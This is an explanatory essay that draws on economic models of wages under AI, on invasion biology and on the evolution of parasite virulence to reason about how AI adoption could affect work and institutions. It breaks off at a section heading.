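People may still have well-paid work even if AI is better than they are at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues this from comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less to do that task than other producers would. For example, an investor who types fast hires a slower typist because typing would take time he could spend investing.

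In Smith's example, enough computing power for a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000 could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200, and Smith says only that anything else she did would be worth much less. Suppose an hour of her engineering is worth $50.

| | Value of an hour as doctor | Value of an hour as engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
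| Human | $200 | $50 |

If the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, they produce $1,050. If they swap, they produce $2,200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but it would have to give up $2,000 of engineering to do $1,000 of medicine, so the human should be the doctor.

The example depends on there being only one hour of AI, because with a second hour the AI could do both jobs. Smith says that AI must therefore face some limit that humans don't, and he proposes computing power, which human brains and muscles don't need. In ecological terms, if a shortage of chips stops AI from multiplying while it still uses little land and energy, the two populations have different limiting resources and can coexist.

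Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that computing will remain scarce. Transistor gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and no gate can be narrower than a carbon atom, at about 0.34 nanometres, so density can improve only about 140-fold. Cheaper computing also creates new uses for it, which keeps demand ahead of supply. But the size of an atom doesn't limit how many chips factories can make. Smith's evidence on that point is Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

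Smith makes an exception for energy. People and AI both need it, so if companies could use more and more of it for computing, they might bid up its price until people could no longer afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. In a preface to a 2026 repost of the essay, he writes that AI taking too much land and energy is a greater danger than AI taking everyone's job. He favours some legal limit on data centres.

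Another reason for optimism is that new kinds of work keep appearing. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how automation takes tasks from workers while innovation creates new ones that people do better. Workers' share of income can hold steady if new tasks keep pace with automation. Smith cites dance therapist and digital media marketer, neither of which was a job in 1950, and notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

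Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reply that new jobs are made up of old tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves defining a goal, writing a draft, reading the answer and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If machines can do every such task, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. The strength of this reply depends on whether there are tasks that machines will remain unable to do, which is an open question, especially for manual work.

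### Wages and the cost of computing

In Smith's example, the doctor keeps her job because an hour of AI is worth $2,000 elsewhere. Suppose companies can build as much AI as they like for $150 an hour in chips and electricity. They will keep building more until competition brings the price of an hour down to about $150. A clinic can then buy AI care equal to five hours of the doctor's work for $150, so it will pay her at most $30 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine and may still have her job, but the wage won't support her if she needs $40 an hour to live.

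Smith answers that cheaper AI would make society richer, which would raise demand for AI's best uses and make it increasingly wasteful to use AI for less valuable ones. This is true while the supply of computing lags behind demand. Once companies can expand that supply at a steady cost, the price of computing settles near that cost, no matter how rich society becomes.

Korinek and Suh examine how wages would reach that point. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, work consists of many small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that requires less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount rises over time. Production needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

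If an economy has ten units of machinery for every worker and machines can do half the tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of machinery and each human task gets only 2 units of labour. Labour is scarce, so it earns a premium. As automation advances, the machinery spreads over more tasks and the workers crowd into fewer. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, every task gets 11 units and the premium disappears. After that, some workers have to do the same tasks as machines, and all workers earn only what a machine earns. In one illustration with these proportions, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

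Korinek and Suh also describe outcomes that are better for workers. If some tasks always remain unautomated and automation doesn't move faster than investment, wages can rise forever. In another scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation but begin to recover after about nine years, as investment catches up.

A resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, makes things worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add one that earns a tenth of all income to their model, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its premium after 25, even though machines never learn to do every task. This result is a counterpart to Smith's exception for energy, and it means that keeping a few tasks for humans may not be enough to protect their wages.

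Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion about what would determine wages after AGI but is more optimistic about their level. In his model, people eventually earn no more than the cost of the computing that would replace them, and their share of all income falls towards zero as computing grows. Yet total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more there than outside, the economy was not using them efficiently.

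The two models conflict less than they seem to. In the basic version of Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise to a peak and then collapse to their level in an economy with no automation, but not below it. Restrepo's baseline is also an economy without computing power. Neither result guarantees that wages will stay at today's level, because computers already do much of today's work.

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other finite resources also limit production, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. However, a rise in combined income would do little to help workers who own no land.

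People may keep some kinds of work longer than these models predict. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that seeing, walking and handling objects are easy for people but take machines a great deal of computation. If essential physical tasks need enough computation, people could continue doing them for a long time and keep a share of the growing economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be human checking of what AI produces. Both kinds of work would give people an ecological niche for as long as machines do them poorly or at high cost.

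### Working horses and the means to live

American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, by which time tractors, lorries and cars had taken over most of their work. Horses were still better at pulling things than at anything else, so they never lost their comparative advantage. Smith explains that feed became cheaper, but city land for stables and people's time to look after the animals became scarce, and both were worth more in other uses. Owners kept a working horse only if its work was worth more than its upkeep.

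The same could happen to human work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

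Horses' survival depended almost entirely on their work, because their owners decided how many to breed, feed and slaughter. People don't need an employer's permission to have children. Many have savings or relatives to fall back on, and in a democracy they can vote for someone who promises to tax AI companies. The decline of horses is therefore good evidence that demand for a whole class of workers can disappear, but much weaker evidence that those workers would starve.

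The evidence on AI also gets weaker as the question moves from jobs to incomes to the means to live. The Remote Labor Index and the layoff counts concern only jobs. The case that AI will lower incomes in general rests mostly on models of economies that do not exist yet. Data centres' 1.7% of the world's electricity and a few thousand square kilometres of solar panels are far too little to deprive humanity of power or farmland, though higher electricity prices can already hurt poor households near a strained grid.

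Markets have nevertheless deprived people of necessities without AI. Smith cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes run short, and late nineteenth-century India, where cash crops for distant buyers are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. He expects most governments to step in if AI began to price people out of energy or food, but the government in India could have stopped grain exports during the famine and chose not to. Mohseni (2026) is less confident than Smith. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* includes the loss of land, energy and materials among the harms humans could suffer if they and a far more capable AI failed to reach an agreement.

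## Invasive species: how newcomers establish, spread and do harm

The competition equations begin with two species already living in the same place. Invasion biology also covers how one of them got there and why it became common. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, reviewed the field for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. They call a species alien if people have moved it outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident, and invasive only if it has also established itself, spread, and harmed native species or ecosystems. They count more than 37,000 established alien species and report evidence of harm for about 3,500 of them.

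People brought in many of the harmful species deliberately, for farms, forests and gardens. Kudzu, for example, was imported as an ornamental plant and now blankets trees in the southeastern United States. But introducing a species isn't always a mistake. Rice from Asia, maize from Central America and wheat from the Middle East now feed people all over the world, as Pearson (2024) points out in *Biological Invasions*.

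### Four stages and the tens rule

An invasion has four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Muskrats, North American rodents, went through all four in Europe. People shipped some to a farm near Prague, and five escaped in 1905. They bred in the wild, and within three decades muskrats had invaded the whole continent, according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*. The radius of their range grew at a steady rate.

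Most species that arrive in a new region don't become pests. In the 1990s, biologists proposed the tens rule, under which about a tenth of species pass each stage of invasion. In Pearson's version, out of 1,000 species that arrive, about 100 survive for a while, 10 form lasting populations and one becomes a pest.

Later counts fit the rule badly. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of introduced vertebrates established themselves and about half of those spread. That means about a quarter of introduced species spread, compared with the one in a hundred the rule predicts. Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley used data on more than 12,000 plant species and found that on average 17–25% of established alien plants become invasive, according to NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024). Rates ranged from 7.2% on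 some mainlands to 33% on tropical islands.

Roy and colleagues give only 6% for plants, perhaps partly because they count each established alien species once worldwide. Pfadenhauer and Bradley calculated rates for separate places, so a weed that is a pest in fifty countries can count fifty times.

Estimates of the share of introduced species that establish themselves, such as the one for vertebrates, may be too high because many failed introductions go unreported, as the ecologist Daniel Simberloff has argued. For example, if 50 of 100 known introductions succeeded but another 400 failed unnoticed, the success rate would appear to be 50% when it was really 10%.

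### Why some newcomers succeed

Newcomers sometimes outcompete native species, which is puzzling because natural selection should have adapted the natives to local conditions better than any newcomer. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* sorts 39 hypotheses about invasions, five of which also suggest questions about AI.

A handful of introduced animals can die out through bad luck, such as a storm or a failure to find mates. Larger and more frequent releases make this less likely. If each of 300 independent introductions has a 1% chance of establishing a population, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The calculation doesn't hold if the introductions share a cause of failure, such as a climate too cold for the species.

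The number of individuals in each release also affects whether a species establishes. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (2018), Cassey, Delean and colleagues combined 11 experimental studies and found that releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. If a release of ten animals has a 10% chance of establishing, a release of 100 has about a 55% chance.

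People in Florida plant Mexican petunia in gardens, and stormwater carries its seeds into nearby floodplain forests. This constant supply helps the plant form dense stands that displace native plants, as Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) describe in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*. Pearson notes that some alien species persist only as long as people keep supplying them. Finding out whether a species is one of these requires stopping the supply.

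**Release from natural enemies.** A species that moves to a new region may leave behind the insects, fungi and diseases that kept its numbers down. When the tropical shrub *Clidemia hirta* was free of its fungal and insect enemies, its death rate was 41% lower and it tolerated more shade. Import laws can add to this advantage, because many countries protect their farms by admitting only plants certified free of pests.

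Introduced species often leave enemies behind. On average, 473 European plant species that have gone wild in the United States are each infected by 84% fewer species of fungus there than at home. But according to Pearson, few studies have shown that losing enemies makes a species more abundant. *Parasites as Drivers and Passengers of Human-Mediated Biological Invasions* notes that small founding groups should leave more of their parasites behind than large ones, yet large groups establish more often. The number of founders therefore seems to matter more than escape from parasites.

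**Resistance by diverse communities.** Where many native species live together, they may leave few resources for a newcomer. If so, European animals should fail more often in North America, which has a richer and less disturbed fauna, than North American animals fail in Europe. Jeschke and Strayer found no clear difference. Pearson reports that the result depends on the size of the area. On small plots, where plants compete with their neighbours, diverse communities tend to resist invasion. Over large areas the pattern reverses, probably because land that supports many native species supports many alien ones too.

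Disturbances such as fire, ploughing and grazing kill resident plants and free up light, water and soil for others. In Hawaii, invasive plants spread where introduced pigs have dug up the rainforest floor. An invader that spreads after a disturbance may be what Pearson calls a passenger, meaning that it follows a change that would have harmed native species anyway. Removing a passenger does little good unless people also deal with the disturbance.

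One invasive species can help another. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, the alien yellow crazy ant caused a steep decline in the native red crabs. The giant African land snail, another alien, then multiplied enormously. Biologists who had studied only the snail might have decided that the island was safe from it.

Jeschke and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for six leading hypotheses about biological invasions. Enemy release and mutual help among invaders had better support than resistance by diverse communities or the tens rule. But support for all six had declined over time, so a hypothesis with strong early support may look weaker later.

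### Invasive species as a cause of extinction

Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, according to Roy and colleagues. They were the sole cause in 16% of extinctions. In another 44%, they acted alongside other causes such as habitat loss or hunting, and it is hard to tell whether the species would have survived without the invader. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives an earlier, lower count, listing invasive species as a cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, or about a third overall.

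Of the global extinctions in which Roy and colleagues name invasive species as a major cause, 90% were on islands. The brown tree snake wiped out the Guam flycatcher, a bird found nowhere else, and black rats eliminated two species of rice rat in the Galápagos. Many island animals had never lived with such predators and had nowhere else to go.

These deaths were caused by predation, or possibly by disease in some cases. There is much less evidence that competition causes extinctions. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction. Habitat loss is a greater threat, as are relationships in which one organism feeds on another, such as predation and disease. Sax and Gaines, in *Species Invasions and Extinction*, found that oceanic islands now have almost exactly one naturalised alien plant species for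 every native one, yet competition from the alien plants has caused few native species to die out. The New York Times (2008) reported their finding that introduced predators caused four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to invaders.

Dov Sax explained the difference to the newspaper: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor may win in wet soil and lose in dry soil, which leaves its rival somewhere to live. Competition can still do a lot of damage without causing extinction. In Roy and colleagues' figures, it accounts for 24% of the documented ways invasive species harm native ones, compared with 18% for predation.

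### Why competitive extinctions may come late

Many native species may already be losing to alien competitors but have not died out yet. Ecologists call such delayed extinctions an extinction debt. Catford and colleagues showed how deliberate planting could create one.

According to a common explanation of how plants coexist, a plant that puts more of its resources into seeds has fewer left for competing, so weak competitors can survive by reaching empty ground first. This balance fails if people keep planting a strong competitor, because that plant no longer depends on its own seeds to reach new ground.

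For two plants, their model reduces to these equations:

dp1/dt = (c1 × p1 + h1) × (1 − p1) − m × p1

dp2/dt = c2 × p2 × (1 − p1 − p2) − (m + c1 × p1 + h1) × p2

Here p1 is the share of sites that the stronger plant occupies, and p2 is the weaker plant's share. They colonise new sites at rates c1 and c2, and both die at rate m. Seeds of the stronger plant arrive from gardens or plantations at rate h1. The stronger plant can take over any site, including one that the weaker plant occupies.

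If m is 0.05 a year, c1 is 0.1 and c2 is 0.3, then with no planting the stronger species settles at 50% of sites and the weaker at about 17%, and they coexist indefinitely. If people steadily plant the stronger species, so that h1 is 0.02, its share rises to 62%. The weaker species, even when rare, then gains about 0.113 new sites a year for each site it holds but loses 0.132, so it is certain to disappear.

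The weaker species disappears slowly. With these numbers, it falls to a tenth of its former share in less than a century, but takes more than 400 years to fall to one ten-thousandth, the level that Catford and colleagues count as extinct. An ecologist who visited after 50 years would find both species and might conclude that they coexist.

Catford and colleagues simulated 250 communities of 20 plant species each. When they gave one species extra seeds or a lower death rate, it drove some or all of the weaker competitors extinct. Extinctions were generally faster and more numerous when disturbance also raised every species' death rate. If the extra seeding was only temporary, most populations eventually recovered. Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the better competitor always wins a site, whatever the soil or weather.

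The fossil record shows that past migrations of species between continents led to few extinctions through competition, which seems to be evidence against large extinction debts. Ricciardi (2007) argues that the past is a limited guide because species now arrive several orders of magnitude faster than in prehistory. Sax and Gaines found that the number of naturalised plants on islands is still rising steadily, and they list delays before extinction among the subjects that need research.

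The argument that extinctions are delayed can explain any absence of extinctions, so it needs a prediction that observers can check sooner. Catford and colleagues supply one. Native species that resemble the invader but compete less well should already be declining, and fastest where people plant the invader most. If their numbers are steady, there is no sign of an extinction debt.

Invaders can also live in a region at low numbers for decades before they multiply rapidly. One reason is that even a population growing at a constant rate adds few individuals while it is small. A population that doubles every year from ten plants has only 320 after five years but more than 10,000 after ten. Other invaders spread only after they adapt to local conditions or a competitor disappears.

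### The dispute over the word "invasive"

Critics object that the terms "invasive" and "alien" bring hostility towards foreigners into biology. Lean (2025), in *Open border ecosystems*, reviews these objections and a more radical argument from economics. According to that argument, newcomers make ecosystems more productive, and native species that can't compete are inefficient "losers" that people should allow to die out.

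Lean, a philosopher, accepts that some of the language is misleading, but he argues that the extinctions are real even if the vocabulary is offensive. Ecologists had themselves asked for more neutral words without recommending that people let alien species spread. Lean also points out that counting local species can hide a loss. Suppose two islands each have ten species found nowhere else. Five common weeds reach both islands, and two native species die out on each. Each island now has 13 species, but the world has lost four. Lean cites an estimate that the number of species takes ten million years to recover after a mass extinction, which is too long to help anyone alive now or their descendants.

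Calling a species "invasive" involves a value judgement, because the term applies only to species that do harm, and people disagree about harm. Pigs damage Hawaii's rainforest, but people there also hunt them for food and ceremony. Roy and colleagues note that a few people often get the economic benefits of an introduced species while many others bear the costs. A biologist can establish that pigs spread weeds, but someone still has to decide how much that matters compared with hunting.

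Anyone who calls AI invasive therefore assumes that it does harm. "Introduced" and "established" don't imply harm, so a researcher can show that an organisation has adopted AI and depends on it before showing that anyone is worse off. Lean adds that nobody can infer from nature how people ought to behave. Even if AI spread exactly like kudzu, a hospital could not decide whether to buy it on that basis alone.

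### Adoption as introduction

AI in a hospital or law firm most resembles a species that people import because it is useful. Managers choose it, pay for it and train their staff to use it. (Software that escaped and copied itself would be more like a rat that leaves a ship.)

In this comparison, transport is an AI model's move from its developer's computers to a new kind of work. A model trained on general text may end up summarising medical records. Introduction is the first trial or purchase. It can also happen by accident, such as when an update adds AI to an office program that staff already use. Parthenium weed similarly reached several countries as seeds mixed into shipments of food aid.

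The arithmetic of repeated introduction also applies to trials of AI. If 300 organisations each have a 1% chance of adopting a product permanently, at least one probably will. But the trials are not independent. They may all use the same model, so one serious flaw could end them all at once. Unlike a gardener who keeps scattering seeds of the same plant, a developer can also study each failure and correct it before the next trial, so the chance of success may rise over time. Organisations have little reason to publicise failed trials, so published success rates for AI may be too high, for the reason Simberloff gives for introduced species.

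### When AI has become established

In biology, a population is established once it can maintain itself without supplies from outside. AI in an office never meets this standard, because someone has to keep paying for it and running the computers. A more useful test is whether the organisation can still work without it. A hospital could switch off its AI for a week and see whether staff can finish all essential work to the usual standard. The AI is not established if doctors simply go back to typing their own notes, but it probably is if the hospital has dismissed its typists and doubled the number of patients each doctor sees.

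Under this definition, an organisation with established AI can no longer do without the company that supplies it, whereas an established plant no longer needs gardeners. A better comparison is saltcedar, an alien shrub that has displaced native willows along rivers in the southwestern United States. In some areas it now provides the main nesting habitat for an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher. If people cleared the saltcedar there before new willows had grown, the bird would have nowhere to nest. A hospital that depends on AI would likewise need to hire and train staff before removing the AI.

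Dependence alone is not harm, since hospitals can't work without electricity either. It makes harm harder to reverse if harm does appear.

A developer that uses investors' money to sell AI below cost resembles a gardener who replants every year. High use at that price doesn't show that the product would last without the subsidy. If the price rises to cover the cost, the product was established in customers' work only if they keep paying for it because they have no other way to do the job, and not if they drop it.

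### How adopted AI could spread

In Taiwan, alien birds that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59% chance of establishing themselves, compared with 23% for the others, according to *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*. Success elsewhere may help AI too, but for a different reason. The birds' record reflects their traits, such as how many habitats they can live in, whereas a manager may buy software because competitors have it, whether or not it works well. Software also doesn't have to spread from place to place as the muskrats did, because organisations on every continent can adopt it on the day of its release.

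Pearson gives a simple formula for an invader's total impact:

I = R × A × E

R is the area the species occupies, A is its average abundance there, and E is the effect of each individual. For AI, these could be the number of organisations that use it, how much each one uses it, and the effect of each use. Suppose 2,000 law firms each send 500 AI-written letters a month, and one letter in 1,000 contains a costly mistake. Clients then receive 1,000 faulty letters a month, but a typical firm sends only one every two months and may not notice a pattern.

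Disturbance may speed up AI adoption. A school that has just lost a third of its teachers has more reason to try an AI tutor than a fully staffed school does. The tutor would be a passenger in Pearson's sense, and banning it would not bring the teachers back. But the tutor could still make the shortage permanent if the school relied on it and stopped recruiting.

One use of AI can also create demand for another. If applicants use AI to write hundreds of job applications, an employer may be unable to read them all and may buy an AI system to sort them, which it might never have wanted otherwise. This resembles the ants and snails of Christmas Island, except that the employer has other options, such as charging a small fee or asking people to apply in person.

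The hypothesis about diverse communities is less useful as a guide. An office that already covers every task well may have little use for AI, while one with unmet needs may adopt it quickly. A council with no Somali translator, for example, could use AI to translate its notices. No translator there would lose work, so rapid adoption in such cases would be little evidence of displacement.

### Audits, liability and professional rules as natural enemies

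A natural enemy limits a species by killing individuals or slowing their growth. For AI in an institution, the nearest equivalents are audits that find errors, liability for those errors, and professional rules about who may do certain work. Each can cause an organisation to abandon AI or use less of it.

Human professionals already face these checks. A surveyor who overlooks a cracked foundation may lose a licence and have to compensate the buyer, whereas a program has no licence to lose. If courts also let the company that uses it avoid paying, AI could replace surveyors even where it does worse work, because it would escape penalties that they face. If the company remains fully liable, AI is released from only some of these checks.

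Rules written for people can also unintentionally favour AI. In American forests, white-tailed deer prefer to eat native plants, which helps three invasive species that grow among those plants. Limits on working hours could similarly favour AI because they restrict staff but not software. This isn't a reason to remove the limits, which protect people from exhaustion.

Researchers could test the idea by comparing how quickly closely regulated and lightly regulated occupations adopt the same AI product. Faster adoption under light regulation would fit enemy release. The comparison would also need to account for how hard the developer had tried to sell the product in each occupation, because sales effort corresponds to the number of founders, which in biology seems to matter more than escape from parasites.

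People can also control an invader by introducing one of its natural enemies, as biologists have done with prickly pear. Legislators can similarly impose audits on a technology, before or after people adopt it. But they may not act. The damage from invasive species is well documented, yet 83% of countries have no national law specifically about them.

### Delays before harm

An organisation that adopts AI can rely for years on the skills of people trained before it arrived. Suppose a profession has careers of 40 years, with equal numbers at each stage, and stops training beginners on the day it adopts AI. After ten years, three-quarters of its trained members are still at work, so experienced people can still review the AI's work for errors. After 30 years, only a quarter remain. The profession may look healthy for most of that time, even though its decline began when training stopped. Counting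 new trainees would reveal the problem long before counting experts would.

Catford and colleagues' model also suggests how people might lose their protection against a stronger competitor. Weak plants survive by reaching empty sites first, and workers may protect themselves by moving into new kinds of work before AI can do them. The freelancers who began applying for a wider range of jobs after generative AI arrived may have been doing this. The strategy stops working if developers bring AI to each new task as soon as it appears, just as repeated planting removes the weak plant's head start.

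The extinction record is somewhat reassuring, because competitors have seldom eliminated other species. By analogy, people may be more likely to lose much of their work to AI than all of it. But that would be little comfort to the people who lose their work, and the evidence comes from plants and animals that compete in varied habitats over a few centuries.

Delays matter most because removal is easiest early on. Over the past century, 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded. Most attempts in the sea and connected waterways failed because the invader could return from elsewhere. An organisation may face the same difficulty. A court can go back to human translators only if translators still exist, which depends on what other courts have done in the meantime.

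## Parasitism: what decides how much harm a parasite does

The snakes and rats that wiped out island species could kill one animal and move on to the next, but a parasite usually needs its host for longer, because the host feeds it and carries it to other hosts. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* (2026) recounts how experiments failed to confirm that parasites always become harmless over time, an inference biologists made for much of the twentieth century.

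In 1982 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and the ecologist Robert May proposed instead that natural selection favours the parasite that infects the most new hosts, which can be one that does a good deal of harm. Biologists call this harm virulence, and theorists usually measure it as the extra death rate among infected hosts. The theory links harm to how a parasite spreads, and one writer has used it to predict how chatbot characters that users pass on to each other will develop.

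### The trade-off between spread and harm

In the simplest model, the number of new infections that one infected host causes is:

R0 = b × S / (m + v)

Here b is the rate of transmission, S is the number of hosts available to infect, v is virulence, and m is the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery or an unrelated death. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) explain in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* that the formula multiplies the rate of new infections, b × S, by the average length of an infection, 1/(m + v).

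If b and m were fixed, R0 would rise whenever v fell, and the least harmful parasite would outcompete the others. Anderson and May objected that these quantities depend on each other. A parasite has to multiply inside its host to spread, and multiplying damages the host. A parasite that multiplies faster is therefore easier to catch and more likely to kill its host.

Suppose that transmission rises with the square root of virulence, so that a parasite has to do four times the harm to spread twice as fast. Then b = k × √v, where k is a constant, and:

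R0 = k × S × √v / (m + v)

R0 peaks where its slope with respect to v is zero, which happens when (m + v) / (2√v) = √v. Multiplying both sides by 2√v gives m + v = 2v, so the peak is at v = m.

The table shows three strains of such a parasite, with m = 0.04 per day and k × S = 2.

| Strain | Virulence per day | New infections per day | Average days infected | New infections per host | Share of hosts killed |
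|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Intermediate | 0.04 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 5 | 50% |
| Severe | 0.16 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The intermediate strain infects the most hosts and kills half of them. The square root is only one possible curve. If b rises as v to the power p, where p is between 0 and 1, the parasite kills a share p of its hosts at the peak, so 90% die when p = 0.9. If b rises in direct proportion to v, there is no peak and selection favours maximum virulence, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* notes. Predicting how harmful a parasite will become therefore requires measuring its curve.

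The direction of change is easier to predict. If hunters start shooting the hosts and m doubles, the best level of virulence in this example doubles too. The parasite gains less by sparing a host that will probably die soon anyway.

*The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* (Turner, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) points out that R0 also leaves out speed. At the start of an epidemic, when nearly every host is available, the severe strain in the table grows faster, by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per day compared with 0.32 for the intermediate one. Once the available hosts have fallen to a fifth of their original number, the intermediate strain holds steady and the severe strain declines. This is Tilman's rule again, with uninfected hosts as the resource. Because the severe strain has the advantage early on, a parasite may do the most harm while it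 is new.

### Spread without a living host

Some parasites can spread after their host dies, and the anthrax bacterium has to kill its host to spread at all. Suppose the parasite in the table also forms spores, and each host it kills leaves enough of them to infect six more. The mild strain then causes 5.2 new infections per host, the intermediate strain 8 and the severe strain 8.8. The peak in R0 moves from v = 0.04 to about 0.125, where the parasite kills about three-quarters of its hosts. If the parasite spread only from corpses, R0 would keep rising with virulence.

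Long survival outside a host can favour more harmful parasites, but only under certain conditions. Biologists call this proposed link between survival and harm the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the mysterious death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. If a parasite spreads only through the environment and its numbers are steady, longer-lived spores help every strain equally, so the same strain still outcompetes the others. Cressler and colleagues list conditions under which long survival does favour more harmful strains, such as when the parasite also spreads directly between hosts or spreads only after the host dies.

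Comparisons between species give mixed results. Among 16 parasites of the human airways, those that survive longer outside the body tend to kill more of the people they infect. Smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium, for example, last much longer than the viruses that cause the common cold. Among 16 viruses that attack the bacterium *E. coli*, the more virulent ones survive less well outside their host. Rafaluk-Mohr (2019), in *The relationship between parasite virulence and environmental persistence*, combined the published data and found that virulence and survival outside the host go together in bacteria and fungi but tend to trade off in viruses.

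The biologist Paul Ewald similarly expected parasites carried by insects to be more virulent, because a person too ill to get up can still infect others through mosquitoes. Theorists who modelled this mathematically found that it does not hold in general, because as an illness develops it can change the parasite's chances of spreading, whether by insects or by direct contact.

The best-supported case is that of parasites that pass from parent to offspring. These parasites need their host to live long enough to breed. In several experiments, they became less harmful when researchers increased this kind of transmission and more harmful when researchers increased spread between unrelated hosts.

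### Myxoma virus in rabbits

In 1950 people released myxoma virus in Australia to kill European rabbits. The virus causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit called the tapeti. The released strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. The virus spread across the rabbits' whole Australian range in five years.

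The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the wild for decades and tested it on laboratory rabbits of the same species. Wild rabbits were becoming more resistant, so a fall in deaths among them could have been due to their resistance or to a milder virus. The laboratory rabbits had not evolved this resistance, so the researchers could use them to measure how the virus had changed.

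Within two years, slightly milder strains that still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits had taken over, even though people kept releasing the original one. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, and they had more time to do so when the rabbit lived longer. Most of the milder strains that replaced the original killed 70–95% of infected rabbits, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that virulence then stayed fairly stable through most of the period up to 1981, with most samples in the middle grades of Fenner's scale, which were still very deadly.

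Anderson and May used these data to support their theory, but with a different trade-off from the square root above. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* explains that they held transmission constant and looked at how long infections lasted. Rabbits recovered sooner from mild strains, so m was higher for those strains. Infections with very mild strains soon ended in recovery and those with very severe strains soon ended in death, so strains in between did best. Another analysis, using data on transmission, found a similar advantage for intermediate strains.

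The rabbits also evolved resistance. When researchers infected wild rabbits with the original strain in the 1990s, most recovered without trouble. This probably favoured more virulent strains again, since a resistant rabbit can clear a mild virus quickly.

A parasite can evolve to be harmless to its host only if virulence affects neither transmission nor the length of infection, as May and Anderson showed (noted in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). In European rabbits, virulence affects both. May and Anderson's result contradicts textbooks that have presented the tapeti and its harmless virus as the end point that parasites and hosts eventually reach.

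### How well the evidence supports the theory

Myxoma is one virus, and biologists know it well partly because it fits the pattern. In *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in animals generally. They reviewed 6,122 studies and found 29 with usable data.

They found good support for the first half of the argument. Parasites that multiply faster inside the host harm it more and spread more readily. The link between multiplication and harm was less secure under the strictest criteria, where it rested on eight studies. It lost statistical significance when they left out one of these, a study of a parasite of monarch butterflies. Neither curve clearly flattened at high rates of multiplication, though the trade-off produces a peak only if there is such a bend.

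The evidence for a direct link between virulence and transmission was weaker. No study met the strict criteria, and the nine that met looser ones showed no clear relationship overall (average slope −0.02, standard error 0.29). For the link between virulence and recovery, Acevedo and colleagues found one usable study, Anderson and May's own analysis of myxoma.

The evidence is thin partly because experiments seldom measure the quantities in the equations. Weighing a sick mouse is easier than counting the mice it would have infected in a field. Cressler and colleagues think the theory is best tested through comparisons, such as whether virulence rises when a parasite gets more chances to spread between unrelated hosts. A theory supported this way can suggest which of two similar parasites will become more harmful, but it is little help with something as unfamiliar as a chatbot unless someone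 first measures how the chatbot spreads.

The theory may also leave out important disadvantages of virulence. *Death is overrated* (2023) proposes that virulence can harm a parasite by leading to detection as well as by killing the host. For example, a farmer who notices a sick hen can remove it from the flock while it is still alive. In the formula, m would then rise with virulence, and the best level of harm for the parasite would be lower.

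### Whether parasites kill off their hosts

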